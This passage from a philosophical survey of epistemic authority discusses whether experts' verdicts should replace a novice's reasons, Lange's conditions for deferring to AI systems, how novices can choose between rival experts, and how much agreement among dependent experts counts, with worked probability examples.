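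Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, imagines a pupil called Sara, who learns that according to Einstein it is not simply true or false that two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and most probably took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she may be counting the same evidence twice. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, restates the argument in terms of degrees of confidence. Any weight Sara gives to her own evidence will move her away from Einstein's degree of confidence, which she has reason to think is more accurate than hers. Lackey objects that Sara could give her evidence some weight and still end up where Einstein did, by giving his word enough weight. Hexsel answers that evidence which makes no difference to her confidence has no weight, so Sara would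 still be replacing her own judgement with Einstein's.

The argument bears directly on the invented example, which assumed that the patient's errors were independent of the cardiologist's. Suppose instead that she knew about the tablets and the bad nights, considered them properly and told him that she was 90% sure. His opinion is then an inferior reading of part of her evidence, and 90% is the right figure for him too. If she had never heard about the tablets, he has something to add. Grundmann accepts this. He holds that an expert's verdict preempts a novice's reasons only under three conditions:

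- The novice has no reason to think that he has relevant evidence the expert lacks.
- He has no reason to think that the expert's judgement rests on considerations from outside her field.
- He has no reason to think that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

With these limits in place, the two views often agree, and what remains to settle in a given case is who has seen what.

Evidence that the expert has not seen can even overturn her verdict. Suppose the patient has several clues that point to "serious", each right 60% of the time and independent of the others and of her verdict. Five such clues multiply the odds on "serious" by about 7.6. Her verdict puts the odds on "harmless" at 9 to 1, so "harmless" is still slightly more likely, at 54%. Six clues multiply the odds by about 11.4, which makes "serious" more likely, at 56%. But the patient would rarely be in this position,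 because six clues of this quality all point the same way on only about 5% of questions.

A patient is unlikely to find six such clues in a heart tracing. He is more likely to have them if the answer depends on facts the expert had no chance to learn, such as which tablets he really took or what a doctor abroad told him. Even then, he may have fewer clues than he thinks, because his racing heart, poor sleep and sense of dread could all come from anxiety, and three websites that agree may have copied from a fourth. He would usually do better to tell the cardiologist what he knows than to weigh it against her opinion himself. She can reconsider if any of it is new to her, and he has no reason to count again what she already knew.

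### Absurd advice and predatory experts

Raising a concern with the expert does not help if the expert is the one who is wrong. In Zagzebski's example, a doctor orders a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Lackey objects that a patient who has given up her own medical reasons has no grounds left for rejecting the order. Zagzebski thinks the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann replies that the patient cannot do this using medical beliefs that the doctor's verdict has already made unusable, just as nobody can show that a lamp's light is not red by pointing out that everything looks red.

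According to Grundmann, the patient needs reasons from outside the doctor's field to reject his judgement. If the doctor had ordered 40,000 pills an hour, she could object that nobody can physically swallow so many. If he told her that she was not in pain, she could reject that too, because she knows about her pain in a way he does not. Without such reasons, Grundmann says, a novice must sometimes accept a judgement that seems outrageous. A feeling of absurdity is not a safe guide. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, most people guess that it would barely clear the ground, but it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. However, Grundmann's solution requires novices to know which of their reasons belong to the expert's field, and that can itself take some expertise.

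Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises a much graver case. As Hexsel recounts it, an American gynaecologist used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects to what such a doctor is doing and he assures her that the procedure is standard. Whether it is standard is a question about gynaecology, so preemption seems to require her to give up the very reasons for doubting him that would expose him.

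Hexsel, defending preemption, replies that the patient must defer to her gynaecologist only if she has good reason to think he believes what he tells her. If he began to behave wrongly before he reassured her, she already has reason to think he is lying. This seems right, since a gynaecologist is no authority on his own honesty. But it helps less when a patient hears the reassurance first, or cannot tell whether her alarm reflects something about him or only her ignorance of medicine.

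On the total evidence view, her alarm counts, but it may not count for enough. If she assumed that doctors are right 90% of the time and gave her own doubts the same weight as the heart patient's opinion, she would still believe him. Her mistake would be to use the 90% figure at all, because it measures how often honest doctors are right, and her alarm is evidence that this doctor is not honest.

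### The loss of understanding

Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) criticises preemption in cases where the novice and the authority already agree, perhaps even for the same reasons. For example, a student might prove a theorem and then hear from her teacher that it is true. Under preemption, the teacher's word should replace the proof as her reason for believing the theorem, which seems perverse if the proof is good.

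Grundmann points out, in answer to a different objection, that the novice still has her preempted reasons, even though she should not use them to judge whether the claim is true. So the student could keep her proof as an explanation of why the theorem holds. This saves most of what she understood, although it is still odd that she should not also believe the theorem because of the proof. How much the loss matters depends on what the person needs. The heart patient may only want to know whether he can stop worrying, but a medical student who never weighs her own reading of a tracing against her teacher's will be badly prepared to read one alone.

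### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange asks what these arguments imply for AI systems. He assumes that a sufficiently reliable system can be an authority, which some philosophers dispute. He uses "AI Preemptionism" for the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange thinks three familiar objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is a machine, although the view is tempting because some systems outperform human specialists at narrow tasks and do not get tired.

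A novice who drops his own reasons may lose something that the authority missed. Lange fears that users who hear of a system's excellent record will assume that it has taken their reasons into account, even if it had no access to them. Replacing one's own judgement with an authority's, known as preemption, can also trap people in a community with bad authorities. People can sometimes recognise a bad human authority by bias, incoherence or bad method, but Lange thinks AI systems offer few such signs, and some of them also select what their users see. A doctor can often reconstruct how a colleague reached a diagnosis, but if she replaces her own reasoning with the output of an opaque program, she may have no medical reasons left for the diagnosis.

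Lange argues for these claims from the general character of AI systems and does not measure how users behave. His point about missing warning signs also applies less well to a chatbot than to a program that labels scans, because a chatbot readily produces hedges and reasons, although these may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

He proposes a rule instead. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

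- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these conditions holds, the user should defer. Lange calls this a total evidence view, but while the user defers, he gives his own opinion no weight, so it does not lower his confidence from 90% to 86%. The condition about reasons the system did not consider is very close to Grundmann's exception for evidence the expert lacks, so a defender of limited preemption could accept most of the rule. The views differ once a condition holds. Lange then lets the user either give the system the new information and ask for another assessment, or weigh that information against the system's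 answer himself. He expects that having to watch for these conditions will keep doctors and other specialists from losing their skills.

### Can a novice tell when the conditions hold?

Suppose the heart patient photographs his tracing and asks a chatbot about it. He can easily tell that he did not mention the tablets, but he may not realise that they matter, and so may not recognise them as a reason missing from the chatbot's assessment. He can also ask another authority and see whether it disagrees. But to apply Lange's rule, he must judge whether that authority is comparably reliable to the chatbot, which is hard if he knows little about either.

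The other two conditions are even harder for him to check. He would notice if he had given a heart tracing to a program that reads chest X-rays, but not if developers had tested a heart-tracing program only on patients much younger than he is. Recurring errors show up over many cases, and he has only one. He also cannot easily check the program's record, for the same reason that Hardwig's layman cannot confirm that his doctor is incompetent. A hospital that follows up thousands of patients can do this much better than any one of them. If the patient has noticed nothing wrong, he may just have been in no position to notice.

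Lange puts much of the burden on the people who build and deploy these systems. They must show sustained accuracy in the system's domain, keep checking its reliability and give users a way to detect when one of the conditions holds. He concedes that few current systems will easily meet these requirements. Some narrow programs for reading medical images come close, if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a structured way to question odd results. But the patient at home with his photograph lacks the medical training that clinicians bring to this task.

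## How can a novice tell which expert to believe?

Preemption and the total evidence view both describe how a patient should use an expert's verdict, but he first has to know whose verdict to use. Suppose one cardiologist tells him his irregular heartbeat is harmless, and another tells him he needs an operation. He has to choose between them long before he could learn enough cardiology to judge for himself.

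Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. He asks whether a novice who remains a novice can be justified in finding one of two rival experts more credible than the other. Hardwig saw no rational way for a layman to settle such a disagreement, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other
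- appraisals by "meta-experts", who rate or certify other experts, including the credentials they award
- signs that an expert has an interest in the answer or a bias about it
- the experts' track records.

Agreement and credentials both depend on other experts, and the patient would have to judge whether those experts are independent and competent. Arguments, interests and track records are evidence about the two cardiologists themselves.

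### Watching experts argue

Suppose the patient hears the two cardiologists debate. Much of what they say will be *esoteric*, Goldman's term for claims that belong to the experts' field and that the patient cannot check from his position. He may not understand the words, or he may understand the claim that people with tracings like his rarely have strokes but have no way to find out whether it is true. He can check *exoteric* claims, such as that he fainted twice last month. Specialists argue mostly from esoteric claims, and the patient is also badly placed to judge how strongly those claims support a conclusion.

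The patient therefore has little hope of what Goldman calls direct justification, which would mean accepting a conclusion because he can see that the premises are true and support it. But he may get indirect justification from how the cardiologists argue. Suppose the first cardiologist answers every point in favour of the operation, while the second never answers the points against it. The patient cannot tell whether any of the answers is correct, but he can notice who has them, and the best explanation may be that the first cardiologist knows more about the subject. If she does, her conclusion is more likely to be true. The patient would then have a reason to think that her reasons are better, without having either cardiologist's reasons himself.

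Both steps can fail, since the cardiologist who knows more may be wrong about this heart, and the one who answers better may not know more. A quick, smooth reply can come from having thought the objection through or from being coached. A careful expert may hesitate because she sees complications that her rival has missed. Goldman admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as among the sophists of ancient Greece and in courts where each side hires its own experts.

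How much fluency counts as evidence therefore depends on how the experts were chosen. If the patient happened to see two cardiologists at his local hospital, and neither had prepared for a debate, he can learn something from the difference in how they answer. If a maker of surgical equipment had picked the second cardiologist from fifty candidates because she was persuasive, he could learn very little about his heart from her fluency.

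### Who gains from the answer

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than anything else on the list. For example, the patient might learn that the second cardiologist earns a fee for each operation and the first does not. Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of it in the other and nothing else to go on, he is justified in trusting the unbiased one more. A biased expert may still be sincere. A witness who regularly testifies for the defence in one kind of lawsuit depends on her reputation for strong testimony, and this can influence what she believes.

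Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared economic analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

If both groups had studied equally good drugs, about 33 of every 100 company-funded reports avoided an unfavourable conclusion that a nonprofit-funded report would have reached. This may overstate the bias, because companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs that already looked like good value. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell how much of the gap comes from bias. Even proof of bias would not settle the original question. The second cardiologist's fee gives the patient a reason to discount her advice, but it is not evidence that his heart is healthy, and some patients do need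 the operations that surgeons profit from.

A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for a novice to detect. If every cardiologist in the country earned more by operating, the patient's two advisers would have the same incentive, and so would any cardiologist he asked for a third opinion. Goldman mentions two ways such a bias can arise. A discipline may exclude people with certain points of view and so fail to collect or appreciate some of the evidence. Or its members may exaggerate their results to outsiders because they compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. He also points to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, despite their many credentials. If experts in a rival field allege a shared bias, the novice will also have trouble judging the allegation, since they may be competing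 for the same funds.

### Claims that become checkable

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. To use them, though, a novice seems to need the right answers to past questions, so that he can tell who got them right. Goldman's solution is that a claim is esoteric, or beyond the novice's ability to check, only from a particular position, and that position can change. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe that day will know. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, she evidently has some way of knowing that other people lack, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy.

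Repairs offer the same kind of test. A driver may not know why his car stopped, but he can see that it starts again after the mechanic replaces the part she said was faulty. Goldman adds that such questions often have so many possible answers that luck is a poor explanation for success. A doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the scientists who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find one workable series of steps among indefinitely many.

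Yes-or-no predictions call for more caution. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average about one of them would get all ten right. That person would look like an expert to anyone who had not heard about the other 999.

Once a novice has verified a few experts, he can extend his confidence to the students they train and the colleagues they vouch for, because he can reasonably expect them to have some of the same skill. Goldman thinks this can give the novice a reason he would otherwise lack to rely on credentials and on the number of experts who agree. But he concedes that novices can only occasionally learn the track records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses.

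The heart patient is not much better off. If he refuses the operation and collapses a year later, he will have learned something about the first cardiologist, but if he has it and feels well, he will never know whether he would have felt just as well without it.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

On some questions, a novice cannot learn from later events which expert was right. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen sorts fields by whether outsiders can test them. He calls a field *obvious* if an average adult can judge some of its results. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and that aeroplanes rarely crash. Someone who understands nothing about aeronautical engineering therefore has a reason to trust the discipline as a whole, and so to give weight to its licences and peer review.

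A field is *subtle* if it takes expertise to tell good work from bad. Nguyen suggests number theory, particle physics and abstract expressionist painting as examples. Outsiders can still have indirect evidence about a subtle field if another field depends on it and produces results they can judge. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for example, and anyone can see that reactors work.

A *cognitive island* is a subtle field with no connection to results that a novice can check. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and suspects that literary theory, philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics may be islands too. A person with bad moral judgement would not recognise a good moral adviser's advice as good. Similarly, a jazz critic's mistakes don't cause a failure that a novice could notice, such as a machine breaking down. Isolation also comes in degrees. Nguyen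 suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for fields like high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could have checked in principle but found very hard to check in practice.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are no use to anybody, because people who need their advice cannot identify them and people who can identify them do not need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. He imagines a friend who quickly reaches the same moral conclusions that take him a month to reach. If he has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism, he can sensibly rely on her. He can also rely on a friend who agrees with him on most moral questions but is better at noticing when a joke or a costume is racially insensitive, which he knows he is bad at. Although he has only his own judgement to go by, he can even come to regard someone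 as wiser than himself if that person keeps changing his mind with arguments he had not thought of.

A novice can rely on his own judgement to choose experts only if that judgement is roughly sound to begin with. An enraged racist will admire more fanatical racists and pick them as his moral advisers, and they will strengthen his convictions. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can happen even when the racist conscientiously checks his views with the people he most respects, without any laziness or a manipulative television channel. Two people with very different moral views also cannot settle their dispute by turning to experts, because they will choose different ones.

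Nguyen considers whether it would help to listen to everyone equally, without first judging who is reliable. He reports that in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this policy promoted true beliefs only if more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise, it promoted whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

Nguyen leaves open how many true islands there are, and some subtle fields are less isolated than they look. Number theory underlies much of the encryption that protects online payments. Even moral advice often depends on facts that an outsider could check, such as whether a harsher punishment reduces crime, and an adviser who keeps getting these wrong deserves less attention. But this tests only the adviser's knowledge of the facts, and a callous person may know them all. A patient can hope to find some evidence about which cardiologist is better at diagnosing heart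 disease, but it is much less clear what evidence would help him choose an adviser on whether he owes it to his children to have a risky operation.

### Does it take expertise to choose an expert?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) thinks the difficulty extends far beyond cognitive islands. He agrees that Goldman's criteria are appropriate and that people use something like them, but he denies that the criteria can show that one novice trusts well while another trusts badly, which he takes to be Goldman's aim. In a long-running public dispute, such as the one over climate change, both sides have articulate speakers with impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of bias.

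Levy argues that novices have trouble judging whether experts' interests have compromised them. People who reject mainstream climate science say that its researchers depend on grants and care about their prestige. A common answer is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would win enormous rewards. Levy replies that gathering strong enough evidence would probably take many years and the cooperation of many laboratories, and that financial and social pressure could prevent such a project from starting. He believes climate scientists are less compromised than the lobbyists who oppose them, but he thinks that seeing why takes real knowledge of how science works. For example, the tobacco industry paid for research into genuine but very rare causes of lung cancer, and a novice would struggle to explain why that money was corrupting when government grants are not.

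Levy raises similar doubts about track records. A driver whose new brake pads work well has evidence that his mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Track records are even harder to judge in disputes over public policy, because a novice cannot score experts' predictions if the experts cannot agree on what happened. For example, researchers have linked the recession that began in 2008 to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the richer countries of the OECD. But there is evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall during recessions.

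Levy compares the novice to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who judges questions in someone else's field. Someone who understands how viruses evolve is usually not competent to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that if even trained scientists are unreliable outside their own fields, novices who judge between experts will be at least as unreliable.

In Levy's view, people who apply the criteria are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the researchers those universities employ. A person who rejects climate science extends trust in the same way from different institutions, and may be just as conscientious about it. Levy therefore thinks philosophers can offer novices little useful advice beyond "trust well". He would rather change novices' surroundings, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider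 reach. He compares this to trade associations and stock exchanges, which helped people do business with strangers once they could no longer rely on personal reputation.

Levy convincingly describes the position of someone who has lost confidence in universities, journals and newspapers alike. His account is weaker as a general argument against Goldman, partly because of the disputes he examines. He says that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. His examples come from the disputes that remain, which track records failed to settle, so they risk making track records look less useful than they are.

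Some track records also give a novice a new reason for trust. The driver who sees his car start again is not relying on any institution he already trusted. Levy could reply that nobody can infer the reliability of climate models from working cars, and for most people that is probably true. But it shows only that this kind of evidence does not cover every field.

The comparison with trespassing is also less exact than it seems, because a trespasser judges the subject itself, while Goldman's novice tries to judge only the experts. Levy argues that in hard cases the novice cannot judge the experts without also judging the subject. But he allows in a note that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch, since the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about.

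Finally, Goldman sets a lower standard than the one Levy supposes a novice must meet. He asks only whether a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than another, and he describes his own conclusions as mixed. The patient who knows about the second cardiologist's fee has a reason to lean towards the first. A clever surgeon might reply that cautious cardiologists also have motives, such as a fear of being blamed when an operation goes wrong. The patient could not refute this without knowing more about medicine, but he is entitled to keep leaning towards the first cardiologist until somebody gives him evidence for it.

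Goldman's criteria therefore seem most useful in ordinary disagreements, like one between two doctors at the same hospital. They are least useful when someone has worked hard to imitate the signs of expertise, which is often when novices most want help.

### How people choose in practice

Philosophers have mostly discussed how novices ought to choose. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, ask how novices actually choose. They report that nobody had yet given a systematic empirical account, so they draw on evidence that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier collected on how people assess messages in general. Much of it resembles Goldman's list. People are more likely to accept a message if its source has been right before, if most others agree with it, or if the source has an incentive to take care over it. But they are also more likely to accept a message that fits what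 they already believe. *Non experts* adds that some groups systematically depart from this pattern and follow anti-science gurus.

People also say they value sensible cues. Branden Johnson asked Americans to rate 22 cues that a layperson might use to decide which of two disagreeing groups of scientists is more likely to be correct. The ratings covered how reliable each cue was, how easily they could find it and how well an average American could use it. The scientists' experience, the quality of their research and their credentials rated highest overall. But these ratings are opinions, and someone may value good research without being able to recognise it.

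Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *'Identify the Expert'*, tested whether people could pick out the better of two advisers. Participants from the general population of England and Wales answered ten two-option economics questions online and saw what two computerised advisers recommended. The Expert always gave the answer that academic economists had agreed on. The Populist gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of ordinary people, which was correct on only four of the ten questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the same questions on their behalf, and earned money for each correct answer.

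The researchers ran three versions. In the basic one, participants saw only their own answers beside the advisers' answers. In the second, they also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. In the third, they saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, in case pride was keeping them from choosing an adviser who disagreed with them.

In all three versions, fewer than half of the participants chose the Expert, so choosing at random would have worked better on average. Yet in the second and third versions, they had enough information to identify the Expert almost every time. Suppose a participant learns that she got four questions right and that she agreed with one adviser on four questions and with the other on eight. The Expert is always right, so she must have agreed with the Expert on exactly the questions she got right, which means the Expert is the adviser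 she agreed with four times. This reasoning fails only if she agreed with both advisers equally often.

Participants chose significantly better after learning their own scores, which suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem. Seeing someone else's answers instead of their own did not improve their choices further. Alysandratos and colleagues conclude that people tend to choose advisers who agree with them, and do not realise that this works well only for someone who already knows the subject.

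This was a harsh test because the advisers offered no arguments, had no credentials and had nothing to gain, so participants could not have used most of Goldman's evidence. Popular opinion on the questions was also usually wrong, and choosing an adviser who agrees with you does much less harm where most people are mostly right. The experiment does show something close to Nguyen's echo chamber in a field where the questions had agreed answers, since participants' mistakes led them towards an adviser who shared those mistakes. It does not show whether Goldman's cues help people choose better.

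People do not always stop relying on an adviser they have seen fail, either. Dillow's *Choosing charlatans* describes a similar experiment in which participants could switch to the expert once they could see that the populist adviser was getting answers wrong. Only about half switched, even though they had a track record to judge by, which is the evidence Goldman considers most promising.

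## Does it matter how many experts agree?

A patient whose two cardiologists disagree about an operation may ask several more and go with the majority. Goldman lists agreement from other experts as evidence that a novice can use, but he warns against simply counting how many agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, hearing an opinion from a thousand of them is no better reason to accept it than hearing it from the guru alone. Similarly, a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four only passed on what they had heard.

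Even a formal model can give too much weight to the number of people who agree. In Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's model for combining opinions, people give some weight to anyone who does better than a random device. The guru's followers believe the same things he does, so they are exactly as reliable as he is. If he deserves weight, each of them seems to deserve it too, and Goldman points out that every extra follower would then pull the novice further towards the guru's view.

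### What a second expert adds

Goldman uses probability to work out when a second opinion should count. Let H be the claim that the patient needs the operation, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both endorse it. Write P(X | H) for the probability that X endorses H if H is true, and P(X | not-H) for the probability that she endorses it if it is false. The argument has four steps:

1. Learning X's opinion multiplies the odds on H by P(X | H) / P(X | not-H).
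2. Learning both opinions multiplies the odds by P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H).
3. The probability that both endorse H is the probability that X does, times the probability that Y does given that X has. The ratio in step 2 therefore equals P(X | H) / P(X | not-H), multiplied by P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).
4. X's opinion had already contributed P(X | H) / P(X | not-H), so Y's opinion contributes only P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).

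Y's agreement therefore supports H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so both probabilities are 1 and his agreement doesn't change the odds of H. The same goes for a follower who agrees with X only 40% of the time, if the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

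Two experts are *conditionally independent* if, given the correct answer, knowing what one said doesn't help predict what the other said. Y can add some support without being fully independent of X in this sense. But we shouldn't ask for experts whose answers are entirely unrelated, since good experts will often agree because both are usually right. Two cardiologists who each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right must agree on at least 60% of them.

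Some invented numbers show how much dependence matters. Suppose H is as likely to be true as false at the start, and each expert endorses a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. X's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which makes H 80% likely. If Y then agrees with her, the result depends on how Y reached his opinion:

| How Y forms his opinion | Chance that Y agrees with X if H is true | Chance that Y agrees with X if H is false | Y multiplies the odds by | Probability of H |
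|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Checks X's reasoning and catches half her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 89% |
| Copies X half the time, otherwise works independently | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

If H is true, the part-time copier agrees with X 90% of the time, because he copies her in half of cases and agrees 80% of the time in the other half. If H is false, the same calculation gives 60%. The doctor who checks X's reasoning always starts from her opinion, but his agreement is stronger evidence than the part-time copier's because he is less likely to accept her mistakes.

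By the same arithmetic, a small group can outweigh a large one. If a guru and his fifty followers endorse H, together they multiply the odds in its favor by 4. Two independent experts who reject it multiply the odds against it by 16, so the novice should be 80% confident that the two experts are right. Goldman likewise thinks that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew something about how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to prefer the creationists.

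### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions wholly dependent on someone else's can sometimes add evidence. Alves and Posselt retell his example of a weather forecast in their survey of this debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a meteorologist's prediction may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad meteorologists themselves. If several sensible people who know her record rely on her prediction of a cold day, a newcomer has more reason to expect one than the prediction alone would give him. Her followers act as meta-experts, whose opinion of her is evidence even though they have no independent opinion about the weather.

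Coady's example works because the newcomer does not yet know how good the meteorologist is. In the table, the patient knew X's reliability. Suppose instead that he thinks X is equally likely to be a competent doctor, who is right 80% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her endorsement makes H 65% likely. He then learns that Y has accepted her opinion without examining him, and that Y is three times as likely to follow a competent doctor as a guesser. This raises the probability that X is competent from 50% to 75%, and the probability of H from 65% to 72.5%.

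Goldman's formula gives the same answer. Competent doctors are right more often than guessers, so if Y tends to follow competent doctors, Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true. Coady is right that someone can rely entirely on another person's word and still add support, but for this patient Y is not a non-discriminating reflector. But no matter how many good judges of doctors follow X, they can only convince the patient that she is competent, which makes H 80% likely. If he already knew she was competent, one independent opinion would raise the probability of H to 94%.

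Coady thinks economists' work on *information cascades* shows an important truth behind Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide in turn, seeing what earlier people chose, until it becomes reasonable to follow the others whatever one's own evidence suggests. Suppose that doctors as reliable as those in the table give their opinions in turn, and that a doctor whose total evidence is evenly balanced reports her own finding. If the first two recommend the operation, the odds in favour are 16 to 1. A third doctor whose own finding points the other way will still put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour, so she recommends it too, and so does everyone after her. A hundred unanimous doctors would then provide no more support than the first two, even though none had been careless.

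Jennifer Lackey, the critic of preemption, made a related objection in 2013. She distinguishes *autonomous* followers, who assess how reliable a source is, watch for reasons to doubt it, and compare what they hear with what they already believe, from followers who do not. Alves and Posselt imagine a food analyst who has not tested a suspect pizza for gluten but accepts a colleague's result because she knows the colleague's work. In Lackey's view, the analyst's agreement adds support even if it rests completely on the colleague's word. Someone who would repeat anything the colleague said adds nothing, but Lackey holds that such a person is not forming beliefs rationally and so is not the colleague's equal. She concludes that equals do not need a rule against counting dependent opinions.

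### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defends the rule with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head. Millions of other people judge by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male.

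If the millions who used the strut method were independent of one another, agreement among just six of them would make it more than 99.999% likely that the chicken was male, leaving aside Dawn's answer. But they all applied the same method to the same chicken, so they were bound to agree. An onlooker has learned only that the two methods disagree, and since the methods are equally reliable, he should think the chicken is as likely to be female as male. Without Dawn's answer, he should have been 90% confident that it was male, whether he had heard from one user of the strut method or all of them.

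The users of the strut method may each have discovered it separately, without ever having met. Barnett concludes that it matters whether someone could have predicted the agreement, not whether one opinion caused another. If a person who knows one opinion could be certain of a second before hearing it, the second is completely dependent on the first and adds nothing to it.

This account can explain why Coady and Lackey are right about careful followers. Suppose a student called Chad considers whether Beth is good at logic, then copies her answer to a logic question. His copying shows that he thinks well of her, but this is new evidence only to an onlooker who did not already know his opinion. If Chad had fallen ill and missed the exam, his good opinion of Beth would have supported her answer just as much.

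An opinion can be unpredictable and still add no evidence, however. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but his answer depends only on Beth's answer and the die. Goldman's formula covers this case, since Chad agrees with Beth five times out of six whether she is right or wrong.

In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends, who work independently, and adopts the majority's answer. She is like a doctor who reads what others have written and reports the prevailing view. If each friend is right 80% of the time, Dawn is right about 90% of the time, so she is the best single person to ask. But someone who has already heard from all three friends learns nothing from her.

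Dependence can also make agreement more valuable. Suppose two doctors are each right only 80% of the time, but one is strong wherever the other is weak, so they never make the same mistake. Any yes-or-no answer they agree on is then certain to be correct. Barnett considers this extreme case unrealistic but thinks milder ones probably occur. A patient seeking a second opinion might therefore prefer a specialist with different training to another doctor from the same school.

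### Large groups and shared evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the votes are conditionally independent. Then in a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties), the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

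If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) examines one use of this reasoning in philosophy. Some philosophers hold that people should suspend judgement when they find that others disagree with them. Critics reply that people need not do so when one side is larger, because a majority can be more reliable than its members.

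When experts all rely on the same evidence, the quality of that evidence limits how reliable their majority view can be. Suppose that 101 cardiologists read the same heart tracing, and that one tracing in ten is misleading, perhaps because someone put the electrodes in the wrong place. The majority view will nearly always correct for individual misreadings, but it will usually be wrong when the tracing itself is misleading, so it will be right about 90% of the time. Asking another thousand cardiologists would not raise that figure, though taking a second tracing might.

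Experts also share some of their evidence. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) works out how this matters when two experts report how confident they are. A marked marble is equally likely to be black or white, but the mark is invisible. An expert looks into a jar that contains it and nine others drawn at random. If she sees that eight of the ten are white, she is 80% confident that the marked one is white. A second expert then looks into a jar with the same marked marble and also reports 80%.

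If someone replaced the other nine marbles between the two inspections, a listener should be about 94% confident, compared with 80% for each expert. If nobody replaced any of them, the second expert saw the same jar, and the listener should stay at 80%. Weatherson finds that the right level of confidence rises almost linearly from 80% to 94% as the experts share less evidence. If they shared about half of it, the listener should be about 87% confident. Averaging the two reports would give 80% in every case.

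### How many sources an average is worth

Experts often estimate quantities, such as a patient's chance of a stroke in the next ten years, and a novice may average several estimates. Suppose that no source tends to estimate too high or too low, and that every source's error has the same variance, which is then the average squared error. Let *n* be the number of sources and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If *r* is 0, knowing one source's error does not help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, all the sources make the same error.

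The variance of the average is then the variance of one source multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. For independent sources, it would just be the variance of one source divided by their number. The sources are therefore as good as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

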